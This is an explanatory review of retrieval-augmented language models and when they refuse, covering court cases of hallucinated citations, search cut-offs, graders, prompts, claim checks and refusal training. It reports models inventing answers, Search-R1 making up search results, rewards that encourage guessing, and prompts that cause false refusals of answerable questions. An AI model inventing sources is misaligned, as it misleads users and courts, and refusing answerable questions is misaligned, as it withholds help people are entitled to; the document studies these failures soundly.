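A test that measures the wrong thing can make retrieval look more reliable than it is. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models as Components of Cognitive Computing architecture*, Nowak-Nova (2026) asked two Polish models, Bielik and PLLuM, to define real estate in Polish law and list the acts that contain or develop the definition. Each model answered four questions with retrieval and four without. Two programs scored the texts for features such as sentence length and the share of difficult words.

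Nowak-Nova concludes that retrieval significantly improved factual consistency and reduced the risk of unsupported content but acknowledges that neither program checks facts. Their scores show that the texts with retrieval were somewhat harder to read. On one common index, the years of education needed to understand the text rose from 12.25 to 13.16 for PLLuM and from 13.93 to 15.48 for Bielik. Nowak-Nova treats this as a sign of more precise legal language, although an invented regulation would also add legal vocabulary.

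Nowak-Nova found a basic error in the text PLLuM produced with retrieval. It stated that real estate "may also be movable", but Polish law treats movable property and real estate as separate categories. This contradicted the correct Civil Code definition that the text had just quoted. The text also gave the impression that acts on planning, local taxes and farmland redefine real estate, though they only use the term for their own purposes. PLLuM's answer without retrieval did not contain the error about movable property. Each version answered four questions only once, so this does not show that retrieval caused the error.

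Even the readability figures look doubtful. For PLLuM, one program gave identical results with and without retrieval on 11 of 13 measures, including the percentages of nouns, verbs and adjectives, although one text has 278 words and the other 928. Such a match is very unlikely and suggests a copying mistake. The study is useful mainly for the error its author found by reading.

### False authorities in court

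Courts mostly find these inventions in filings by lawyers or people representing themselves. Demir reports that on 19 October 2026, a public database by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 matters, someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support. Some cases involve errors in judges' own orders. The database covers only errors that someone noticed, and courts have become more alert to them, so the increase in cases does not show that models invent more than they used to.

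Few of the rulings establish how the error arose. In 2025, a lawyer named Chinweze asked a New York court not to punish him for citing wrong and non-existent authorities. According to a New York State Unified Court System record, he said he had used "West Law supported by Google Co-Pilot". Westlaw is a legal database and Copilot is a Microsoft product, so his account leaves unclear which tool produced the citations and whether it searched for them.

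In February 2026, a federal judge in New York entered default judgment against a company in a trademark case because its lawyer, Steven Feldman, had repeatedly filed false AI-generated citations. The judge wrote that Feldman "has not, and apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes", according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026). The client lost the case without a decision on its merits. Feldman said he could not check some citations because he no longer had access to certain research databases. He did not explain how the false citations arose, so the role of retrieval is unknown.

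*Mercante v. Tarzia*, decided in October 2026, provides the clearest link to a legal research tool. The person who wrote the filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Demir presents the case as a real-world example of the failures that *Hallucination-Free?* measured. It is still unclear whether the tool's search missed the right authority or the tool misdescribed one it had found.

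Courts have held the person who files a document responsible for it, as the Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot. American appeal courts have imposed fees and fines for unverified citations and referred lawyers to their professional bodies. California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output. In June 2026, the Supreme Court of Texas gave preliminary approval to a rule under which anyone who signs a filing vouches that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

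## Can instructions and separate checks make a system report that nothing was found?

Most organisations responsible for a model's invented answers cannot retrain the model, but they can change the search, check the passages before the model answers, change the instruction in the prompt, and check the finished answer. All of these measures can reduce missed refusals, but several also make the system withhold or damage good answers, and few studies measure both effects.

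### A minimum score for the search

The easiest remedy is to discard passages whose similarity score is too low and refuse to answer if none are left. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building RAG systems, both offer this kind of cut-off.

A near match passes the similarity check because the score measures whether two texts are about the same subject. The resident's question and the town's page on the tourist tax are both about short-term lets. The page doesn't name the licensing agency, but the name would be only a few words in a passage of hundreds, so its absence barely changes the vector. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) reports the same problem when the sources are tables of data. Embedding models reliably found the group of tables on the right subject, but often did little better than chance at picking the one that held the answer.

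Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt tested in *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) whether a search's top score shows that it found at least one relevant document. Across 11 search methods and 28 datasets, they calculated how often a successful search had a higher top score than a failed one, where 50% is chance. On questions that require logical reasoning, the figure was between 52% and 61% for every method.

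The gap between the first score and the 25th worked better than the top score alone. The idea is that a passage containing the answer should stand out from the rest. A system that answered every reasoning question got 63.5% right. Answering only the half with the highest top scores raised this to 64.5%, while answering the half with the largest gaps raised it to 68.8%. Calculating the gap takes almost no extra computation, because the search has already produced the scores.

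It may not work everywhere, though. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an offline app that answers medical questions for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. There, the margin between the best passage and the others separated relevant from irrelevant passages only 57% of the time, compared with 72% for the plain score. The paper also reports results at particular cut-offs, counting a passage as good if it gives complete and specific information.

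| Minimum score | Passages kept | Share of kept passages that are good | Share of good passages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70% | 26% | 90% |
| 0.55 | 36% | 35% | 63% |
| 0.60 | 11% | 41% | 24% |

Even the strictest cut-off keeps more bad passages than good ones, and by then it has thrown away three-quarters of the good ones.

Developers often choose the cut-off that best retrieves relevant items. *Evaluation of LLMs in retrieving food and nutritional context for RAG systems* (2026) derived three candidates from the average distance between all the vectors in its database and kept the one that gave the best retrieval. This procedure does not test whether the system returns an empty list when there are no relevant items.

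A better search does not necessarily help either. In the Minecraft test, Thakur and colleagues added a step that rewrote the question for the search engine and another that reranked the results. Correct refusals fell in all 12 models they tried, plausibly because a better search finds passages that are closer to the question but still don't answer it.

### Searching for exact terms

Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, go back to a kind of search in which a query may match no documents. In their system, LogicalRAG, the model writes queries with AND, OR, NOT and quoted phrases. The search engine returns only documents that meet those conditions and ranks them with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search.

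In the town's case, the model might search for "short-term let" AND licence, find nothing, and then try "holiday flat" AND (permit OR registration). If several sensible queries fail, the model has some evidence that the collection doesn't cover the subject. An embedding search would return the tourist tax page each time, because a reworded question has nearly the same vector as the original. Zeng and colleagues found that the results of successive searches for the same thing overlapped less in LogicalRAG than in a system that combined keyword and embedding search.

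They then took 400 questions from each of three datasets and deleted the passages that supported the answers. Both systems used the same model and could search up to eight times per question. On average, LogicalRAG refused 82.8% of the questions and answered 8.3% wrongly, while the combined search refused 76.7% and answered 12.8% wrongly. The models answered the rest correctly despite the deletion. LogicalRAG refused more often on all three datasets, and with 1,200 questions the difference is too large to be chance.

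Zeng and colleagues attribute the gain to exact search conditions, which they say make a failed search a clearer signal. That is likely, but they did not test it separately, and the two systems also had different instructions. The model using LogicalRAG was told to relax its query when it got no hits and to avoid paraphrases that retrieve the same passages.

The researchers do not report false refusals, which exact search could easily cause. If a leaflet says "visitor accommodation" and the model never tries that phrase, it will conclude that the answer is missing. Accuracy on answerable questions is a partial check for this problem. On a Wikipedia-sized collection, LogicalRAG scored 71.7% and the combined search 71.6%. On smaller collections, LogicalRAG was about two points behind on average, and almost seven behind on the dataset with the longest chains of facts. It also trailed by about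 three points with a small model, which was presumably worse at writing queries.

The result is consistent with the finding that repeated searching lowers correct refusals. Thakur and colleagues compared one search with several, while Zeng and colleagues compared two kinds of repeated search, so LogicalRAG might still refuse less often than a system that searches once. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) reports that when search agents fail on unanswerable multi-step questions, they either invent an answer or keep searching until they run out of attempts.

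Exact search is faster, however. Zeng and colleagues indexed the large collection for it in 1.3 hours, compared with 52 hours for the combined system. With 16 requests at a time, an exact search took 75 milliseconds instead of 231. Both systems needed between three and four searches per question.

### Judging the passages before the model answers

A developer can also have a second model judge what the search returns, without changing the search itself. Joren and colleagues built such a check from two signals. A language model acting as a grader reads the question and the passages and labels the context sufficient or insufficient. The answering model also estimates its own chance of being right.

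The best grader was Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example in its prompt. It matched the human labels in 93% of 115 cases, and in 87% without the example. For the combined method, the researchers used a cheaper grader called FLAMe, which was right in 88% of cases. FLAMe can read only 1,600 tokens at a time, so they split the context into pieces and counted the whole context as sufficient if any piece was. This could misjudge the context when a question depends on two linked facts that fall in different pieces.

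They measured the model's confidence in two ways. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether the answer was correct. For commercial models, where that many calls would cost too much, they used a single prompt to request the two most likely answers and a probability for each.

A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then combines the signals into a score between 0 and 1. Written as an estimate of the chance that the answer is sound, it has the form

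$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\,c+d\,s)}}$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence and $s$ is 1 for sufficient context and 0 for insufficient. The regression learns the weights $a$, $b$ and $d$ from answers that the researchers have already marked. The system gives the answer if the score reaches a threshold and refuses otherwise.

Suppose the weights are −2, 3 and 1.5. An answer with 80% confidence scores 0.87 if the context is sufficient and 0.60 if it is not. An answer with 30% confidence and insufficient context scores 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the system refuses only the last. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lowers coverage, because the system then also refuses the confident answer with insufficient context.

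Joren and colleagues compared this method with one that used confidence alone. At the same coverage, selective accuracy rose by more than 10 percentage points for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA when the model answered only its safest questions, and by more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. Gemma showed no gain on Musique, where the regression gave the grader's label a weight of zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, so its low confidence probably already identified most of the errors.

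The system could instead refuse whenever the grader finds the context insufficient. Joren and colleagues rejected this because it would discard the many correct answers that strong models give without sufficient context. But the retrieved text doesn't support those answers, so a system that must answer only from its sources should follow this rule.

How much a grader would help a service like the town's depends on how often it errs. Judging by the published scores, the best grader mislabels roughly 7% of sufficient contexts and a similar share of insufficient ones. In the constructed test of 100 questions, the model missed 18 of 30 refusals and falsely refused 5 of 70 answerable questions. If this grader checked the context first, missed refusals would fall to one or two and false refusals would rise to nine or ten. This estimate assumes the grader and the model err independently, which is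 optimistic because a near match that misleads one may well mislead the other.

*Trust or Abstain?* (2026) measures the trade-off in raising the threshold for SABER, another method of selective answering. With Llama 3.1 8B, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.30 reduced the share of questions answered from 84.0% to 74.3%, and the share of answers that were wrong from 27.1% to 21.0%. Per 100 questions, that removes about seven wrong answers and two or three correct ones. With Qwen2.5 7B, the same change removes about 13 wrong answers and three correct ones.

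### Telling the model to refuse

Most developers try an instruction first because it takes little effort to add. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, that describes when a model should not give a definite answer. On AbstentionBench, the prompt made both ordinary and reasoning models refuse more often without significantly lowering precision, the share of refusals that were correct. The researchers still doubt that a prompt can fix how a model reasons about uncertainty.

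Precision can stay the same while false refusals increase. In the constructed test, the town's model made 12 correct refusals and 5 false ones, a precision of 71%. If an instruction doubled both numbers, precision would still be 71%, but the false refusal rate would rise from 7% to 14%.

Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026), in *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*, measured false refusals in Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. They asked it 150 questions about Australian court decisions, once with the right context and once with a random passage from an unrelated document. They instructed it to reply "Given context is not sufficient to answer" if it could not answer from the context. It refused 87.3% of the time with the wrong context, but also 53.2% of the time with the right one.

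Without that sentence in the prompt, the model almost always answered when it had the right context, so it could read the passages well enough. When it had the wrong context, the paper reports that it "produces responses" 79% of the time and counts these as failures to refuse. But the typical responses it quotes state that the context lacks the requested details, which is a refusal in ordinary words, so the 79% is not a rate of invented answers. The paper mentions invented answers only among "the remaining cases". If that means the other 21%, the instruction prevented few invented answers and caused many false refusals.

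Maniyar and colleagues conclude that prompting alone cannot make small models refuse selectively, and they turned to training. Their test clearly shows this limit of prompting for one model with 1 billion parameters. The test is less informative about near matches, because it used random legal documents, which are easier to recognise as useless.

The Zanzibar app had the opposite problem. With a plain prompt, Google's Gemma 4 replied with some version of "see a doctor" to 32.7% of the questions in a set of Kenyan medical cases. The app's users are nurses and midwives who need to know what to do. A new prompt cut these replies to 3.2% and raised the share of key facts in the answers from 13.9% to 27.9%. But potentially harmful answers also rose, from 12.8% to 15.7%, according to an AI judge. In a separate test with good passages supplied, answers whose main fault was an unsupported addition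 rose from 28 to 55 out of 2,989.

The effect of a prompt also depends on the model. *MAM-AI* reports that with a longer version of the prompt, dangerous answers from Gemma 3n, an older small model, rose from 4 to 15 out of 312, while potentially harmful answers from a far larger Qwen model fell by half. A developer who changes models needs to test the prompt again.

The search tool can also report that nothing was found. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested models on 557 questions after removing the passages that answered them from a collection of 21 million. When the tool returned a one-sentence refusal instead of irrelevant text, two Qwen3 models refused 97% of the questions on average, up from 23%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 57%, up from 28%. Refusal rates were on average 51 percentage points higher with this sentence than with an instruction in the system prompt. An explanation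 worked better than a code alone, and a mild warning had no effect.

Some models responded differently. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory whatever the tool returned, and their refusals rose by only 2 points. They followed the system prompt better, with a gain of 16 points. Search-R1, a model trained to use search, ignored the message and made up search results.

In this experiment the message appeared exactly when it should, because the researchers knew which passages they had removed. A real tool has to detect when relevant passages are missing. The researchers tried several detectors, from a simple predictor based on search scores to a language model acting as judge, and all of them fell well short of perfect accuracy. A model that follows the message 97% of the time will presumably follow a false alarm almost as often, so for such models the number of good answers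 lost depends on the detector's accuracy.

None of this protects against a passage that states a false answer, where *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* found that prompts work poorly.

### Checking the answer claim by claim

The last opportunity comes after the model has written its reply. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied a check that works in stages. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people have marked every unsupported passage. A detector first reads each answer with its source and flags the suspicious ones. A program then splits a flagged answer into single factual claims. For each claim, another model, the verifier, answers yes or no to whether the source supports it, and the system computes

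$$P(\text{support}) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

from the probabilities of the two words. If the result is below 0.5, the system deletes the claim, replaces it with a sentence from the source, or has a model rewrite it.

One answer claimed that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible prison term but not the date. Deleting the claim removed both, while rewriting it gave "She could face 15 years in prison", which is the best result. In another case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a true but irrelevant sentence about its menu.

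The detector missed 203 of the 943 faulty answers in the test, or 22%, and these went to the reader unchanged. It also flagged 176 of the 1,757 sound answers, and the system edited 83.5% of those. The verifier caused most of this unnecessary editing. It caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it marked as unsupported were actually unsupported.

Mulakkayala and colleagues had three language models judge the results. All three found the fewest faulty answers after deletion, which kept 64% of the text, and the most after rewriting, which kept 80%. This ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the size of the improvement, because deletion lowered the share of answers judged faulty by 39 percentage points according to one judge and by 4 according to another, and all three judged most of the sound answers faulty even before any editing.

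Even an accurate verifier would miss some failures that matter for refusal. When the World Bank service described the wrong livestock project in Nigeria, each claim could have matched the file it cited, even though the reply answered a different question. A claim copied from an outdated leaflet would also pass. Deleting a false claim doesn't produce a refusal either. If the system deletes the mention of the Municipal Short-Stay Authority, the resident gets a shorter reply but isn't told that the documents don't name the agency. A developer would have to add a rule that replaces the reply with a refusal when the claim that answers the question fails the check.

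The check can also mistake a refusal for an invention, since no passage supports the sentence "the documents do not state this". *MAM-AI* had to replace its first judge because it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. The next system used a dedicated detector, Lynx, which made the same mistake, and then GPT-5 to sort the answers Lynx flagged. In one set of flagged answers, GPT-5 found 79 contradictions or unsupported additions, 63 omissions and 27 refusals. A service that used only the detector could delete its own correct refusals.

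### Comparing the remedies

The following figures come from different models and questions, so they indicate the kind of trade-off each remedy involves and do not rank them.

| Remedy | Missed refusals or faulty answers | False refusals or damaged answers | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity cut-off of 0.60 (*MAM-AI*) | 59% of the passages kept are not good enough | Loses 76% of the good passages | None |
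| Exact-term search (Zeng and colleagues) | 17.2% missed, against 23.3% with combined search | Not reported | Three to four searches per question, each cheaper than a combined search |
| Best grader, refusing on every "insufficient" (Joren and colleagues) | Roughly 7% of insufficient contexts pass | Roughly 7% of sufficient contexts blocked | One model call |
| Grader and confidence (Joren and colleagues) | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold | Grader calls, plus one confidence prompt or at least 25 calls |
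| Instruction to a very small model (Maniyar and colleagues) | 12.7% missed with unrelated text | 53.2% | A sentence in the prompt |
| Claim-by-claim check (Mulakkayala and colleagues) | 22% of faulty answers not flagged | About 8% of sound answers edited | One detector call, then about nine verifier calls per flagged answer |

For the town's service, the grader looks like the best choice. It needs only one extra call, runs before the model writes anything, and can trigger a fixed refusal that gives the number of the enquiries desk. Its 93% comes from only 115 cases, so the town should first test it on its own leaflets, including questions for which the search returns near matches. A claim-by-claim check adds more when answers are long. A reply that only names an agency and a regulation contains one or two claims, and the grader would already have stopped it if it had found the passages insufficient.

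## Can a model be trained to refuse only when the answer is missing?

Search cut-offs, graders and claim checks leave the model itself unchanged. An organisation that can train its own model can also train it on examples of when to refuse. Such training can easily change how often the model refuses, but whether the model also learns to check the passages first depends on the examples.

### Building the examples

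A basic training example has a question, passages that lack the answer, and a refusal as the target reply. The town could take the resident's question about short-term lets, attach the leaflet on waste collection and the page on the tourist tax, and set "The town's documents do not state this" as the target. Training on this example makes the model more likely to give that reply to that prompt.

A model can learn when to refuse without reading the passages. If every training question about licences ends in a refusal, for example, the model can predict the reply from the question alone. In their legal study, Maniyar and colleagues prevented this by using each of 1,918 questions twice, once with the right context and the correct answer as the preferred reply, and once with context from an unrelated document and a refusal as the preferred reply. Because the question is the same both times, the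 model has to use the context to determine which reply to give.

The choice of wrong context matters too. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) took the 100 questions of Legal RAG Bench and removed the passage that answered each one, along with every passage from the same part of the handbook, so that a neighbouring passage could not supply the answer. Four general-purpose models correctly refused 95.0% of the time when the replacement passages were random, but only 74 to 77% of the time when keyword search or either of two modern embedding models picked them. Random passages therefore make easy examples, and a model trained on them may learn little about handling near matches.

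Training a model to refuse can fail if the training set leaves out examples in which the answer is missing. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) trains a model to use its retrieved passages and its memory, and to refuse when neither has the answer. With the full training set, the model refused 65.0% of the questions it should have refused. Without the examples in which both sources lacked the answer, it never refused correctly.

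### What the model knows and what the passages contain

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, use the permissive standard, so they consider the model's memory as well as the passages. The answer may be in both, only in memory, only in the passages, or in neither, and a refusal is correct only in the last case. To estimate which answers Qwen2.5 7B had in memory, they asked it each question repeatedly without passages.

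They then trained the model in two ways. R-tuning used no passages and trained the model to respond "I don't know" to questions it had gotten wrong. In-context fine-tuning put passages in the training prompts. In one version, all the passages were irrelevant, and the target was the correct answer if the model could already answer correctly and a refusal if it could not. Another version added examples that mixed relevant passages with irrelevant ones, and the target for these was always the answer.

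The table shows how each version handled ten passages. The irrelevant passages were near matches from a search. The missed-refusal rates follow from the other published scores.

| Training | Missed refusals, all passages irrelevant | False refusals, all passages irrelevant | All refusals, all passages irrelevant | All refusals, one passage relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35.5% | 36.3% | 0% |
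| R-tuning | 24% | 67.8% | 71.7% | 7.0% |
| In-context, irrelevant passages only | 42% | 27.0% | 42.3% | 23.0% |
| In-context, both kinds of example | 90% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 0% |

R-tuning mostly made the model more cautious, by the researchers' measure. The model answered far fewer questions it should have refused, but it made almost twice as many false refusals. In-context training on irrelevant passages reduced both kinds of error.

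Under strict grounding, the ranking of these two methods reverses. When all ten passages are irrelevant, the model should refuse every question, and R-tuning came closest, refusing 71.7%. When one passage did contain the answer, R-tuning also caused fewer false refusals (7.0%) than training only on irrelevant passages (23.0%). That training included no useful passages, so the model learned to rely on its memory. R-tuning would be better for the town's service, which should answer only from its documents, although Zhou and colleagues criticise it for making false refusals worse.

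Adding examples with relevant passages eliminated the false refusals when one passage was relevant, but the model then hardly refused at all. Those examples always had an answer as their target, so they lowered the share of refusals in the training set, which may explain the result.

### When the other examples teach guessing

Joren and colleagues also tried refusal training, and it backfired. They trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved context and changed the target for 400 of them to "I don't know". In one version they picked the 400 at random, and in another they picked only questions with insufficient context. These are the results on Musique:

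| Version | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Trained without refusals | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| 400 refusals, chosen at random | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| 400 refusals, insufficient context only | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

After training on either set of refusal examples, the model refused less often than before and still gave far more wrong answers than refusals. Results on HotpotQA were similar: with refusal examples targeted at insufficient context, the refusal rate fell from 9.2% to 2.0%, and wrong answers rose from 44.2% to 56.8%.

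The other 1,600 examples probably explain much of this. Only 44% of the questions in the HotpotQA data had sufficient context, so about 1,120 of the 2,000 did not. The targeted version trained the model to refuse 400 of those and to give the original answers to the remaining 720 or so. When evidence was missing, the model was therefore trained to answer almost twice as often as to refuse. The researchers also kept whichever saved version of the model gave the most correct answers, so refusals did not count in a version's favor. The trial is good evidence that adding some refusals to ordinary question-and-answer data can fail, but weaker evidence that a consistent training set would fail too.

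### A refusal-trained model for banks

*FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, based on Google's Gemma 3 12B, that answers bank customers' questions. The model's training data was more consistent because its developers wrote or selected answers that drew on the supplied passages. The developers worked at Backbase or Kasisto, the companies behind the system, so they have a stake in its success.

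The training set had 98,648 examples. In 17,795 of them, a question from a real banking conversation came with passages on the right subject that lacked the answer, and the target was "I don't know". These refusals made up 18% of the set, though the paper gives their share as 22%, which is their ratio to the other examples. The developers tried values from 10% to 30%. They report that with too few refusals the model invented answers, while above 26% it refused too many questions it could have answered.

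The order of training also mattered. The developers first trained the model to answer from passages, using 60,354 examples, and then trained it on a second set that contained all the refusals, which made up 46% of that set. They tested the effect of this order on 258 questions from three financial institutions. A version trained in two stages refused 13.2% of the questions, and 56% of those refusals were correct. A version trained on all the data at once refused 46.5%, and only 39% of those refusals were correct.

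The finished model, FinRAG-12B, refused 12.0% of the questions, compared with 4.3% for the original Gemma and 20.2% for GPT-4.1. Katerenchuk and colleagues describe 12.0% as calibrated and GPT-4.1 as refusing too often, but their own figures cast doubt on this. The version trained on everything at once made about 47 correct refusals, so at least that many of the 258 questions, or 18%, were unanswerable. FinRAG-12B refused about 31, so it missed at least 16 unanswerable questions even if all its refusals were correct. GPT-4.1's rate is closer to the minimum for a perfect system, although it may have refused some answerable questions.

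The developers also compared FinRAG-12B with an older model at a large American credit union, using 3,297 customer queries over seven months. Both models used the same search and documents. The share of queries resolved without passing the customer to a person rose from 77.4% with the older model to 84.5% with FinRAG-12B. Customer satisfaction rose from 59.5% to 62.9%, which could be chance. The service evidently became more useful, but these figures do not measure how well it refused, because a query could count as resolved if the customer believed an invented answer and left.

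### Training on pairs of replies

Supervised training gives the model a reply to copy, while preference training also gives it one to avoid, such as an invented answer. In *Divide-Then-Align*, a model trained only with supervision refused 78.6% of the questions it should have refused, but only 43.1% of its refusals were correct. Adding preference training raised the share of correct refusals to 61.7%, but the model then refused only 65.0% of the questions it should have.

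Maniyar and colleagues improved both with preference training alone. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on their paired legal contexts and tested it on 150 new questions. Refusals rose from 87.3% to 99.3% when the context was wrong and fell from 53.2% to 1.5% when it was right. The model's answers also became more similar to the reference answers.

This is the clearest evidence that a very small model can learn to decide from the context whether to answer. But the wrong contexts in both training and testing were random documents, not near matches. The researchers also tested the model with passages from a real search, but in that test they measured only how similar its answers were to the reference answers, not how often it refused correctly.

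Franzone and colleagues used near matches as well as random passages to train reward models, which score replies. Developers can use those scores to train another model. Four language models wrote 2,400 replies, and a fifth judged them. The researchers turned the judgements into 1,220 pairs of replies, in which an attempt to answer ranked above a refusal if the context contained the answer and below it otherwise.

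The lengths of the replies created a problem. The standard method scores a reply $r$ of $T$ tokens by adding up the logarithms of their probabilities:

$$s(r) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t \mid \text{prompt}, r_{<t})$$

Each logarithm is zero or negative, so longer replies tend to score lower. Where refusal was correct, the refusals averaged 12 tokens and the answers 104. If every token had a probability of 0.8, the refusal would score about −2.7 and the answer about −23.2. The refusal would score higher only because it is shorter, and a similarly short refusal would also score higher when the context contained the answer.

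To remove this bias, the researchers rewrote the short replies to make them longer. Before training, Ministral 8B preferred the better reply in 59.3% of the legal pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Training on the original legal pairs raised this only to 61.9%. Training on the rewritten pairs, combined with pairs from a general benchmark, raised it to 84.9%.

However, the rewriting also replaced rejected refusals with invented answers where the context contained the answer, so those pairs no longer penalised false refusals. A scorer that favoured every refusal could do well on the rewritten pairs. The general benchmark is better evidence of selectivity. On its refusal pairs, the trained model's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 93.0% when the context was sufficient, and from 30.0% to 78.0% when it was not. The study did not test whether training with these scores improves a model that writes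 answers.

### Rewarding a refusal more than a mistake

Reinforcement learning can score a model's complete replies without giving it example replies to copy. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), most leading search agents are trained with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Like ordinary benchmark grading, this rewards guessing, because a refusal scores no better than a wrong answer. The remedy is to score a refusal above a wrong answer but below a right one.

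Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (2025) uses 1, 0 and −1. The table shows the expected reward for answering at three levels of confidence, and whether answering or refusing yields the higher reward.

| Chance of being right | Rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0 | Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 |
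|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05, so refuse | −0.90, so refuse |
| 30% | 0.30, so answer | −0.40, so refuse |
| 60% | 0.60, so answer | 0.20, so answer |

The first scheme favours an answer whenever the chance of being right is above 10%, and the second only when it is above 50%. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) therefore treats the reward for refusing as a setting that controls how often a model refuses.

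The model does not calculate these chances. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, samples several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group contains one refusal and three wrong answers. Under the *TruthRL* rewards, the average is −0.75 and the refusal scores 0, so refusing becomes more likely. If the three answers are correct instead, the average is 0.75 and refusing becomes less likely. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, every reply in the first group would score 0, and the model would learn nothing from it.

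*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the refusal reward during training. The adjusted reward beat a fixed three-level reward on only 17 of 31 test sets.

All these rewards depend on whether the answer is right, so a correct answer from memory earns the full reward even if no passage supports it. Strict grounding needs a reward for judging the evidence. *GRACE* (2026) comes closer by rewarding the model for correctly marking whether its passages are sufficient, but when they are not, the model may still give its best answer from memory, with a warning.

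Wang and colleagues used their scheme to train two small models on data that included unsolvable mathematics problems. In the version they preferred, Qwen3 4B's correct refusals of such problems rose from 5.5% to 74.2%. On TriviaQA, without documents, its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%. Its correct answers also rose, from 33.7% to 45.4%, so the gain was not just extra caution. During training, the other model quickly learned to stop giving wrong answers and only later began to give more correct ones.

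### Does learned refusal carry over?

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that learned refusal can depend heavily on the prompt. Half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed this instruction from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, apparently because the model had learned to refuse only when instructed to. The researchers recommend keeping an explicit instruction in the system prompt.

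The questions in that experiment came without retrieved documents, so the result may not hold for RAG. But FinRAG-12B could have the same weakness, because it was trained and used with the same prompt, which included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if no source was relevant. A developer who later shortened such a prompt could lose the refusals without noticing.

Some evidence suggests that training carries over to new subjects. When Franzone and colleagues trained Ministral 8B only on the general benchmark, its accuracy on the legal pairs rose from 59.3% to 67.6%. Training it on Australian criminal law and the general pairs raised its accuracy on American housing law from 54.2% to 70.4%, and slightly improved its accuracy on American bar exam questions. Two Qwen models gained less than three percentage points on either American test. Both tests always supplied the relevant legal text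 and asked the model to pick the right conclusion, so they measured the use of evidence, not refusal.

Other studies test models on new kinds of unanswerable question, mostly by having them answer from memory. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) compares R-tuning with a method that weights training examples by how well the model knows the answer. On questions outside the training data, including some about made-up concepts, 91.0% of the newer method's "I don't know" replies were correct, compared with 81.6% for R-tuning. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that one training method led to more refusals on questions with false premises and on questions about invented concepts. That method also had the highest refusal rate on ordinary factual questions, so part of the improvement may be general caution.

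Work on images supports training with missing evidence, but the examples may not need to be near matches. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), general refusal training did not stop a model from describing things that its image did not show, but training with unsuitable images did. Random unsuitable images worked as well as matched ones, although the model trained on matched images was more accurate on real images. The comparison used one model and one training run, and a wrong image may be easier to spot than a passage that lacks one fact.

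FinRAG-12B and the legal study by Maniyar and colleagues each train a model to refuse with one fixed sentence, which is a problem when the sources contain only part of the answer. If the town's search found the licensing agency but not the regulation, a model trained this way would have no example of a reply that answers only half the question, so the town would have to write such examples itself.
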